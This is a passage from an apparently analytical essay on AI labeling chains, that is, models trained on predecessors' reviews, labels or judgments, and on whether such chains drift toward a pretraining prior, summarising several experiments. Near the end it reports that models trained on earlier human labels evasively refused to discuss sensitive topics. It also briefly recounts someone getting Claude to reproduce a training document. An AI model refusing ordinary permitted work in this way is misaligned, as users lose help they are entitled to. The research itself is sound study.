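In the experiment most like a chain of labelers, models pass on judgments of scientific papers. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, on official reviews from 2018 to 2023 of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. This first reviewer then reviewed the 2024 papers.

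Ho and colleagues trained four successors, starting each from the first reviewer's weights and using the same number of reviews of 2024 papers. Depending on the successor, the first reviewer had written 0, 33, 66 or 100 percent of these reviews, and the rest were official reviews. All four successors then reviewed the same 2,000 held-out papers.

The successor trained only on official reviews gave 20.1 percent of its submissions a 3, which recommends rejection, compared with 11.2 percent for the successor trained only on AI reviews. The first gave 33.4 percent a 6, and the second gave 40.0 percent a 6. The first also used the scale more evenly, with a rating entropy of 2.31 (equivalent to using about 5.0 ratings equally often) compared with 2.18 (about 4.5 ratings). Its ratings matched at least one official reviewer 74.55 percent of the time, compared with 72.53 percent for the second.

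The difference was larger than two points for weak papers. When an official reviewer had given a paper a 3, the successor trained on official reviews also gave it a 3 in 36.0 percent of cases, compared with 21.8 percent for the successor trained on AI reviews. The successor trained on AI reviews gave these papers a 5 or 6 in 68.5 percent of cases, compared with 54.7 percent for the one trained on official reviews. So the judgments became more lenient toward weak papers as well as less varied.

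The change in ratings did not grow steadily with the share of AI reviews. With 33 percent AI reviews, the successor gave even fewer 3s (8.9 percent) and more 6s (43.3 percent) than with 100 percent. The text of the reviews changed more steadily. As the share of AI reviews rose, three reviews of the same paper by the same model differed from each other by about 4, 8 and 11 percent less.

Ho and colleagues then trained another generation, comparing successors of the model trained on no AI reviews with successors of the model trained on 33 percent AI reviews. When the new generation trained only on official reviews, the two groups wrote equally varied reviews. When the new data contained 33, 66 or 100 percent AI reviews, the group with earlier exposure wrote reviews of the same paper that were 3.0, 5.1 and 7.9 percent more alike than the other group's. Earlier exposure thus made later exposure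 more harmful, while a round of official reviews seemed to undo most of the damage to variety. The experiment can't show whether the inherited weights or the training reviews caused the effect, because each predecessor supplied both.

### Did the reviewers drift toward their base model?

Researchers would need to know how the base model rates papers before calling these changes drift toward a prior. Idahl and Ahmadi (2024), in *OpenReviewer*, tested the same Llama model on 400 papers from ICLR and another conference. Its average rating was 8.1 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for human reviewers. After training on 79,000 human reviews, the model also averaged 5.4.

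The ratings from Ho and colleagues' reviewers collected around 6, which was already a common rating. If the reviewers had drifted toward this prior, their ratings should have moved toward 8. Ho and colleagues also tested the untrained Llama model on their own papers, but only as a baseline. The table uses their figures to show how much of the gap to the base model the AI reviews closed.

| Measure | Official reviews only | AI reviews only | Untrained Llama | Share of the gap closed |
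|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches an official rating | 74.55% | 72.53% | 33.93% | 5% |
| Average distance from the official rating | 1.146 | 1.152 | 2.679 | Under 1% |
| Rating entropy | 2.31 | 2.18 | 1.53 | 16% |
| Difference between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.075 | 20% |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.610 | 0.579 | 0.572 | 81% |

The last three measures moved toward the base model, but any process that makes reviews more alike would have moved them the same way. Average distance from the official rating is more informative because the base model's ratings are far too generous. That distance hardly changed, but this is not decisive, because ratings near the middle of the scale tend to be closer to the official average, which could hide a small upward shift. The share of 8s would be a better test, since drift toward the base model should raise it and concentration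 around 6 should lower it.

The sampling temperature could explain part of the concentration, even without any pretraining bias. Ho and colleagues sampled the reviews at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the more likely choice even more likely. At that temperature, a reviewer that favours one of two ratings by 60 to 40 would write the favoured rating 66 percent of the time. A successor that learned this proportion perfectly and sampled in the same way would write it 76 percent of the time.

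The successors started from a reviewer that had already learned from six years of official reviews, so their prior was that reviewer's judgments, not the original Llama model's. Training on that reviewer's reviews would change a successor little, while the successor trained on official reviews learned something new about 2024. Some of the difference between the two successors could therefore come from this new learning rather than from a loss in the other successor. Comparing both with the first reviewer's ratings would separate these effects.

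Ho and colleagues studied one base model and only two rounds of AI reviews. Their error margins come from running the same trained models three times, so they don't measure how much retraining would change the results. The team also tried to repair the model trained on AI reviews by using 500 official reviews to adjust its internal activity. Agreement with official ratings rose to 73.42 percent, but reviews of the same paper became even more alike.

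### Chains of labels with right answers

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, ran a longer labeling chain with 5,000 small photographs in ten categories. The first network trained on the true labels, the second on an even mixture of true and model labels, and all later networks only on model labels. Over 25 generations, accuracy peaked early and then declined. The networks' predictions became less varied before the decline was visible.

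Zhang sharpened the labels before passing them on, which turned a 60 to 40 prediction into about 98 to 2. Sharpening this much is close to recording only the most probable label, so the chain resembles the maximizing learners described earlier more than the sampling learners in the theorem. The experiment can't identify a prior, because every chain started from correct labels. A test would need some chains to start from labels with a known error, such as many cats labeled as dogs.

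Zhang also trained language models on their own text, and the results show why a company might notice a problem late. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the variety of predictions fell by about a quarter in two generations, while the model got better at predicting human text. By the fourth generation it was clearly worse at this than at the start, and it kept getting worse. When real text made up a tenth of the training data, the model stayed close to its original performance through ten generations.

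Models were also harder to repair later in the chain. Zhang took a smaller model from four points in a chain and briefly retrained each version on a mixture with 0.5 percent real text. Afterward, the generation 8 model had about twice the generation 2 model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With 10 percent real text and four times as much training, all four models recovered to a similar level.

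In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models label problems that grew harder each round and then train on those labels. In one version, the model answered each whole problem directly. In another, it answered simpler parts, and a fixed rule combined the answers. They measured the accuracy of the labels in every round, and the table shows the results for the first and last.

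| Task | Rounds | Whole problem | Combined parts, no filter | Combined parts, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through a grid | 12 | 0% throughout | 99.1% to 93.8% | No filter |
| Addition | 8 | 0% throughout | 38.0% to 3.2% | Above 96% throughout |
| Longest run of a repeated symbol | 8 | 87.1% to 54.9% | 94.5% to 89.5% | Above 96% throughout |
| Short computer programs | 3 | 7.9% to 0.5% | 90.6% to 80.6% | Filter rejected nothing |

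The declines don't measure the effect of the chain alone, because later problems were harder and the models continued training on problems from their initial training. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, the accuracy of the largest model's combined labels rose from 65.2 to 70.5 percent.

The addition task shows how a consistent labeling error can ruin a chain. The rule added numbers in blocks and joined the results, which gives a wrong answer when a digit carries from one block to the next. In the first round, 60.9 percent of the labels were wrong, nearly all for this reason. Shin and colleagues' filter removed every problem with such a carry, without looking up any answers. After eight rounds, the model trained on the filtered labels solved 93.7 percent of sums with 8 to 23 digits, while the model trained without the filter solved 33.5 percent.

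Filtering can also leave gaps in what a model learns. In the task about repeated symbols, the labels never showed two strings joining to form a run longer than any in either string. The final model was right 97.6 percent of the time on strings longer than those in its initial training, but its accuracy was close to zero when joining two strings produced a run at least three symbols longer than any in either one. A company might find that its labelers were accurate overall but could no longer make a kind of judgment that its filters had always removed.

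### Judges that learn from judges

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several methods that retrain AI judges on judgments made by AI. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, one model writes several answers, scores them and trains on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Meta-Rewarding also has the model compare its own judgments, and it trains the model's judging as well as its answering.

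Self-Taught Evaluators starts from unlabeled instructions written by people. For each instruction, a model generates a good answer and a deliberately worse one, so the pair is already labeled. A judge model then generates an explanation and a verdict on which answer is better, and the explanation enters the training data only if the verdict matches the label. After training on this data, the improved judge repeats the process.

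The known label used as a filter also comes from a model. Suppose the model that writes the pairs is biased against naming doses in answers about painkillers. It could produce its "worse" answers by adding doses, and the filter would then reward judges for sharing that bias. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) likewise warns that repeated rounds could amplify the initial model's biases. Testing for this amplification would require tracking verdicts on particular topics from round to round.

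*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a similar loop in research on search engines. AI judges label training data for a search system, and the system's output then helps train the next judges. The paper suggests watching for a steady decline in agreement with human judgments. A company that checked only overall agreement could miss a larger decline in one kind of judgment. In Ho and colleagues' results, overall agreement fell by two points while agreement on weak papers fell by fourteen. Checking each kind of judgment separately would catch such a change sooner.

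### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | What passed on | Starting model | Generations or rounds | Filtering | Starting data | Prior measured separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Text | Fixed | 10 | None, random or by quality | Two kinds | No |
| Kovač and colleagues, political tweets | Text, with new human posts | Fresh, one of four | 20 | None | Five mixtures | No |
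| Ho and colleagues | Reviews and ratings | Inherited | 2 | Malformed reviews removed | One kind | Base model tested, but not as a prior |
| Zhang, photographs | Labels | Not stated | 25 | None, but labels sharpened | One kind | No |
| Shin and colleagues | Answers to harder problems | Inherited | 3 to 12 | None or by known errors | One kind per task | Initial accuracy only |

The two experiments that started from several kinds of data passed on text, and they provide evidence that the starting data loses its influence on grammar and political tone. The experiments that passed on judgments or labels each started from one kind of data, so they provide evidence that judgments change but can't show where those judgments would end up.

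Researchers could run a more direct test with Ho and colleagues' materials. They could train one first reviewer on harsh reviews and another on generous ones, then start every successor from the untouched Llama model. They could sample ratings at a temperature of 1 and run both chains until the ratings stopped changing. If both chains moved toward the untouched model's ratings, that would be strong evidence of drift toward its prior. If each chain instead concentrated on the rating most common at its start, the cause would more likely be how the models learned or produced ratings. As with prompted chains, researchers would need to repeat the test with the pretrained version to separate the effect of pretraining from that of chat training.

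## How far published AI labeling pipelines meet the conditions of the proof

The theorem assumes that learners share a prior, learn only from their predecessor's data, and sample from their posterior. Developers have published enough detail to check these conditions for a few pipelines, though the most detailed accounts are the oldest. The chains in those accounts are very short, and people or written rules influence the labels at some point.

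### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without human labels about harm. People supplied 16 written principles instead. A model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, answered prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. It then criticized and revised each reply four times, following a randomly chosen principle each time. Anthropic trained a fresh pretrained model on the revised replies.

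This new model then wrote two replies to each prompt, and a labeler, usually a pretrained model with no chat training, chose between them. The labeler's prompt contained a few worked examples and one principle, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Anthropic used 182,831 of these judgments and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a preference model, or reward model. Reinforcement learning then moved the chatbot toward replies that the preference model scored highly.

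The pipeline contains one generation of model labels. Its labeler had not learned from an earlier labeler, so the pipeline shows only how a chain could start. The harm labels came directly from a pretrained model's interpretation of a principle, so a chain that began with them could already be close to the pretraining prior and drift little further.

People supplied 43 percent of the comparisons but none of the ones about harm, so the overall share of human labels is a poor guide to how well human judgments protect a particular rule. In the painkiller example, the human comparisons might favour answers that name a dose, because those are more helpful, while the model's harm labels might favour answers that don't.

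Bai and colleagues trained the preference model on the labeler's probabilities instead of only its preferred reply. If the labeler gave one reply a 60 percent probability, they trained the model toward 60 percent, which preserves the uncertainty that is lost when only the most probable reply is recorded. They found that using probabilities worked much better than recording a simple choice.

When the labeler reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent. The team then limited them to between 40 and 60 percent, because the chatbot otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. Zhang's chain of photograph labels instead made each label more confident before passing it on.

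### Self-rewarding language models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline closer to a chain, in which a model scores its own answers and trains on the results. The team first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. An earlier version of the model had written the scores and explanations in the scoring examples, and the team kept only the examples whose scores agreed with human rankings.

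Two rounds of self-labeling followed. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, scored each three times and averaged the scores. It then trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, with 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. Each round inherited its starting model from the previous round.

The model sampled its scores, but averaging them and keeping only the extremes brings the labels closer to its most probable judgments. Suppose the model slightly prefers answers that name no painkiller dose. Nearly all pairs that differ mainly in this respect will favour the answer without a dose, and the pairs will not record how slight the preference was.

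The self-labeling rounds used no new human labels, but another company's model, Claude 2, helped determine when to stop by comparing versions of the model saved during training. GPT-4 rated the final model's answers better than those of the round before in 47.7 percent of comparisons and worse in 12.5 percent, with ties in the rest. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model's scores came to match human rankings more closely, although it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. These results show that a short chain can improve overall quality, but they can't show whether its verdicts on particular topics moved toward Llama's prior.

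*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. To see where such a loop could lead, we can put this reward into the standard formula for reward training. Let $\pi_t(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model in round $t$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the reward:

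$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta\log \pi_t(y\mid x)}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If a model starts with a 60 percent probability on one of two answers, that probability rises to 69 percent after one round, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three. The loop amplifies the starting model's bias, which might be a pretraining prior but might also have been learned from the human examples at the start.

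### How Anthropic uses Claude's constitution

According to Anthropic's January 2026 account, Claude ranks responses and also writes material that helps it learn the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might matter, and responses that fit its values. Claude models may also learn from the constitution itself. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document describing its values, which Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed was part of the model's training. The version Anthropic later published is more than 35,000 tokens long.

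The announcement omits most of the information needed to apply the theorem and calculate where Claude's judgments would settle, or how quickly. It does not include how many generations of Claude have trained on a predecessor's rankings, whether each new model starts from its predecessor's weights, how Anthropic samples or filters the rankings, or how many human labels it mixes with them.

| | Constitutional AI | Self-rewarding models | Claude's constitution |
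|---|---|---|---|
| Did the labeler learn from earlier model labels? | Usually not | Yes | Possible, but extent undisclosed |
| Generations of model labels documented | One | Two | No number given |
| Starting model | Pretrained model | Inherited | Undisclosed |
| Form of the labels | Probabilities | Best and worst of four answers | Rankings, method undisclosed |
| Human labels | Helpfulness only | At the start | Undisclosed |
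| Written principles | 16 | Scoring instructions | A long constitution |

### Rubrics and judges from other model families

Recent research often replaces a single verdict with a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), two OpenAI models do the labeling: GPT-4o writes the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B checks answers against them. The scores then train two small models, one Qwen and one Llama. According to the paper, training can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring. But any bias here comes from the judge's model family, and the small models do not later replace the judge.

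Developers can also use human preferences to train the model that writes the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) rewards this model when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. Part of the reward comes from another model's rating of the rubric's quality.

*EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model to write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. A separate model lists one to five points that a good critique should cover, without seeing any human critiques or the correct choice. A model with fixed weights then checks the critique against the list. This checker may be biased, but its bias can't grow from one generation to the next unless the developer replaces it with a model trained on its output.

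These papers describe research methods, and none of them shows how a company trained a chatbot that the public uses.

### Do fine-tuned models fall back toward pretraining?

The argument that AI labelers will drift depends on their having a strong prior from pretraining. Some evidence for such a prior comes from fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to return toward their pretrained behavior, a tendency it calls elasticity.

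The theory treats a language model as a program that compresses data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Suppose a model is trained on a large dataset, such as pretraining text, and a small one, such as examples of safe answers. If someone then adds a little data of a third kind, the model's fit to the small dataset worsens much faster than its fit to the large one, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. Pretraining text can be thousands of times larger than safety data, so the predicted difference is very large. But the proof assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, and developers train on them one after another.

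In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three versions of each model during training. They had the saved versions answer new prompts, then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers and vice versa. Training earlier versions on later versions' answers gave a lower training loss (a measure of prediction error) in all 27 comparisons. On average, the loss was 16 percent lower for general instructions, 11 percent for truthfulness and 5 percent for safety.

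Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The text also differed between the two directions, and the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict. The results are consistent with a pull toward pretraining but don't establish one.

A second experiment trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first but lost their safety faster, and the decline then slowed. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial decline was faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. But the second stage deliberately taught the unwanted behaviour, so part of the decline was ordinary learning.

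Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that a model can return to a better earlier state as well as a worse one. They used 8,192 examples per training stage. When they trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, safety quickly returned to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. Models trained on harmful advice and then on good advice recovered just as readily.

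In another test, the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Safety still declined, and faster when the safety training had been narrow, for example when every answer was the same refusal. This is better evidence of a pull, because the second stage did not teach unsafe answers. But Huang and colleagues had used the same set of ordinary instructions to prepare all their models before the experiment, so the models may have been returning to that preparation rather than to their pretraining.

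The return was also incomplete. The researchers took versions of Gemma-2-2B whose behaviour had returned to its starting level and measured how well they predicted the safe answers from the first stage. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the base model, −1.152 after a short first stage and −1.041 after one eight times as long. The second stage used similar prompts and could account for some of the improvement over the base model, so the further rise with a longer first stage is better evidence that some effect of the safety training remained. Models with a longer first stage also relearned the safe behaviour faster when trained on the safe answers again.

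### Pretraining also affects how models learn

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning by swapping datasets. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual instruction dataset and on the other's, three times per combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same options are worded differently.

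Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more distinct groups. Grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Even a score of 0.104 means that the groups overlapped a lot. Models built on Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

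The biases were not always visible before fine-tuning. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects logical judgments, the pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and the pretrained T5 scored −0.03, both close to zero. After each model's usual fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. Most of the models fine-tuned on the other model's data still showed a bias in the direction typical of their own pretraining. A company that tested its model only before fine-tuning could therefore miss a bias that appears during fine-tuning.

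More preference data may not remove such differences either. Besides training their own reward models, Christian and colleagues examined a pair, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The gap between the two was still striking. However, that training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities, so it may have preserved its preferences too.

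None of these experiments is a labeling chain. The researchers chose the data for each stage, and only Ji and colleagues' first experiment trained one version of a model on another's answers. They do bear on how much evidence it takes to move a model away from its pretraining, and how easily the model moves back. With a fixed starting model, every successor starts from the original base model, so drift can occur without any model falling back. With an inherited starting model, unrelated training could weaken a judgment that the weights had preserved, but the trace that Huang and colleagues found could make that judgment easier to restore.

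### The argument that AI labelers will drift

The argument for drift combines these findings with the theorem. It has five premises:

1. New labelers learn what to approve mainly from labels that earlier models wrote.
2. The chain runs long enough for the original judgments to lose their influence.
3. The labelers share a pretraining prior that is strong enough to affect what they learn.
4. The way they learn and write labels lets that prior affect the result.
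5. Nothing from outside the chain holds the judgments in place.

If all five are true, later labels should reflect the pretraining prior more than the first human labels do. The labels will match the prior exactly only if the theorem's stricter conditions also hold.

Models can learn from earlier models' labels, as the self-rewarding models did for two rounds. Anthropic says that Claude's rankings can train its successors, but not how much of their training comes from those rankings. Lambert observes that leading companies still value human preference data, which is a reason not to assume that most of it does. If a company instead used one frozen judge to train many generations of chatbots, they would all learn that judge's bias, but there would be no chain of labelers to amplify it.

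The number of generations matters less than the number of relevant labels in each generation. By the earlier painkiller calculations, two generations could be enough to change a judgment on a very rare topic, but would be far too few for a common one.

The evidence for a strong prior is good. Models with different pretraining learn different things from the same data, and even a large amount of preference data only reduces the differences. Whether a company's successive labelers share one prior depends on how the company chooses their base models.

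Constitutional AI records labels as probabilities, which preserve the labeler's uncertainty, whereas self-rewarding training turns small differences in score into clear preferences. Like maximizing learners, self-rewarding training could exaggerate a slight bias if batches often leave the successor to guess.

The last premise is the weakest as a general claim, because principles, human comparisons or filters enter every pipeline described above. When such evidence reaches each generation, the chain should end somewhere between that evidence and the prior. But human labels on helpfulness may not keep a rule about harm from drifting, and a filter for accuracy can't prevent drift in judgments that have no checkable answer. Drift is most plausible for topics that rarely come up and that neither the human labels nor the principles address.

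### Would a new base model stop the drift?

If a company built its next labeler on a new base model with a different prior, the chain would have no single prior to converge to. Its judgments could settle closer to the prior of whichever model training data changes least, as in Navarro and colleagues' simulations of chains whose learners had different priors.

New base models may be more alike than this objection implies. Christian and colleagues compared the chat versions of seven Llama 3 models with those of three Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama model leaned toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model toward "Love" in all 21 pairings. The gap generally grew with model size. A company that moved to a larger model in the same family might therefore keep a similar prior or get a stronger one.

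Switching to a different model family would change the prior more. Qwen-based reward models leaned even further toward words about relationships than Gemma-based ones. But switching only changes what the judgments converge toward, and does not restore any information from the first human labels that the chain has already lost.

### Does a written constitution stop the drift?

A constitution seems to avoid the bottleneck because every generation can read the same text. This is a strong objection to the argument for drift for rules that the text states clearly. When people passed advice about berries along a chain, they lost the reasons behind it, and the advice became prohibitions. Anthropic previously gave Claude a list of standalone principles but now explains its reasons in the constitution, so a successor that reads those reasons doesn't have to guess them from labels.

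However, models can still supply the interpretation when the wording stays the same. Suppose labelers have a prior of 80 percent on the strict painkiller rule, and a passage in the constitution is eight times as likely to have been written by someone who wanted the lenient rule as by someone who wanted the strict one. After reading it, each labeler gives the strict rule 33 percent. If they are sampling learners who all read the passage, their chain also settles at 33 percent. A passage that favoured the lenient rule by 100 to 1 would lower the figure to 4 percent. If the constitution contained nothing relevant to doses, the figure would stay at 80 percent.

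People can also revise the written principles to correct problems, but only the problems they notice. In *Constitutional AI*, models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases of reassurance to most of their replies. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

The text also does not always stay the same. Anthropic calls its constitution a living document and asked earlier Claude models for comments while writing it. People made the final decisions, but a model's judgments could still enter the document through those comments and reach later models as written rules.

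### Is the prior worse than the labels it replaces?

Drift toward the prior is harmful only if the prior leads to worse judgments than those of the people who wrote the first labels. Constitutional AI provides some evidence that it may not. Anthropic's earlier human labelers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, so models trained on their labels often refused to discuss sensitive topics. Models trained on AI labels about harm explained their objections instead, and crowdworkers preferred them.

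The crowdworkers who made this comparison had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while those who wrote the earlier labels had simply chosen which answer was more harmful. Clearer instructions might have improved the human labels too. The AI labels also came from a pretrained model guided by written principles, so the result doesn't show that the prior alone would have produced good labels.

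In a separate test on 438 comparisons written by the researchers, large pretrained models that reasoned step by step were approaching the accuracy of a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, even models that had learned to give harmful advice improved when they moved back toward their starting state. But the Llama model rated scientific papers far too generously before it was trained on human reviews, so at that stage it would have been a poor replacement for human reviewers.

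The prior may thus be more accurate than the labelers on some topics but not others, and it may lose that advantage over time. If a regulator lowered the maximum dose of a painkiller after a model's pretraining, new human labels could reflect the change at once. Drift toward the prior would then bring back the old dose, even if the prior had been more accurate than the labelers when pretraining ended.
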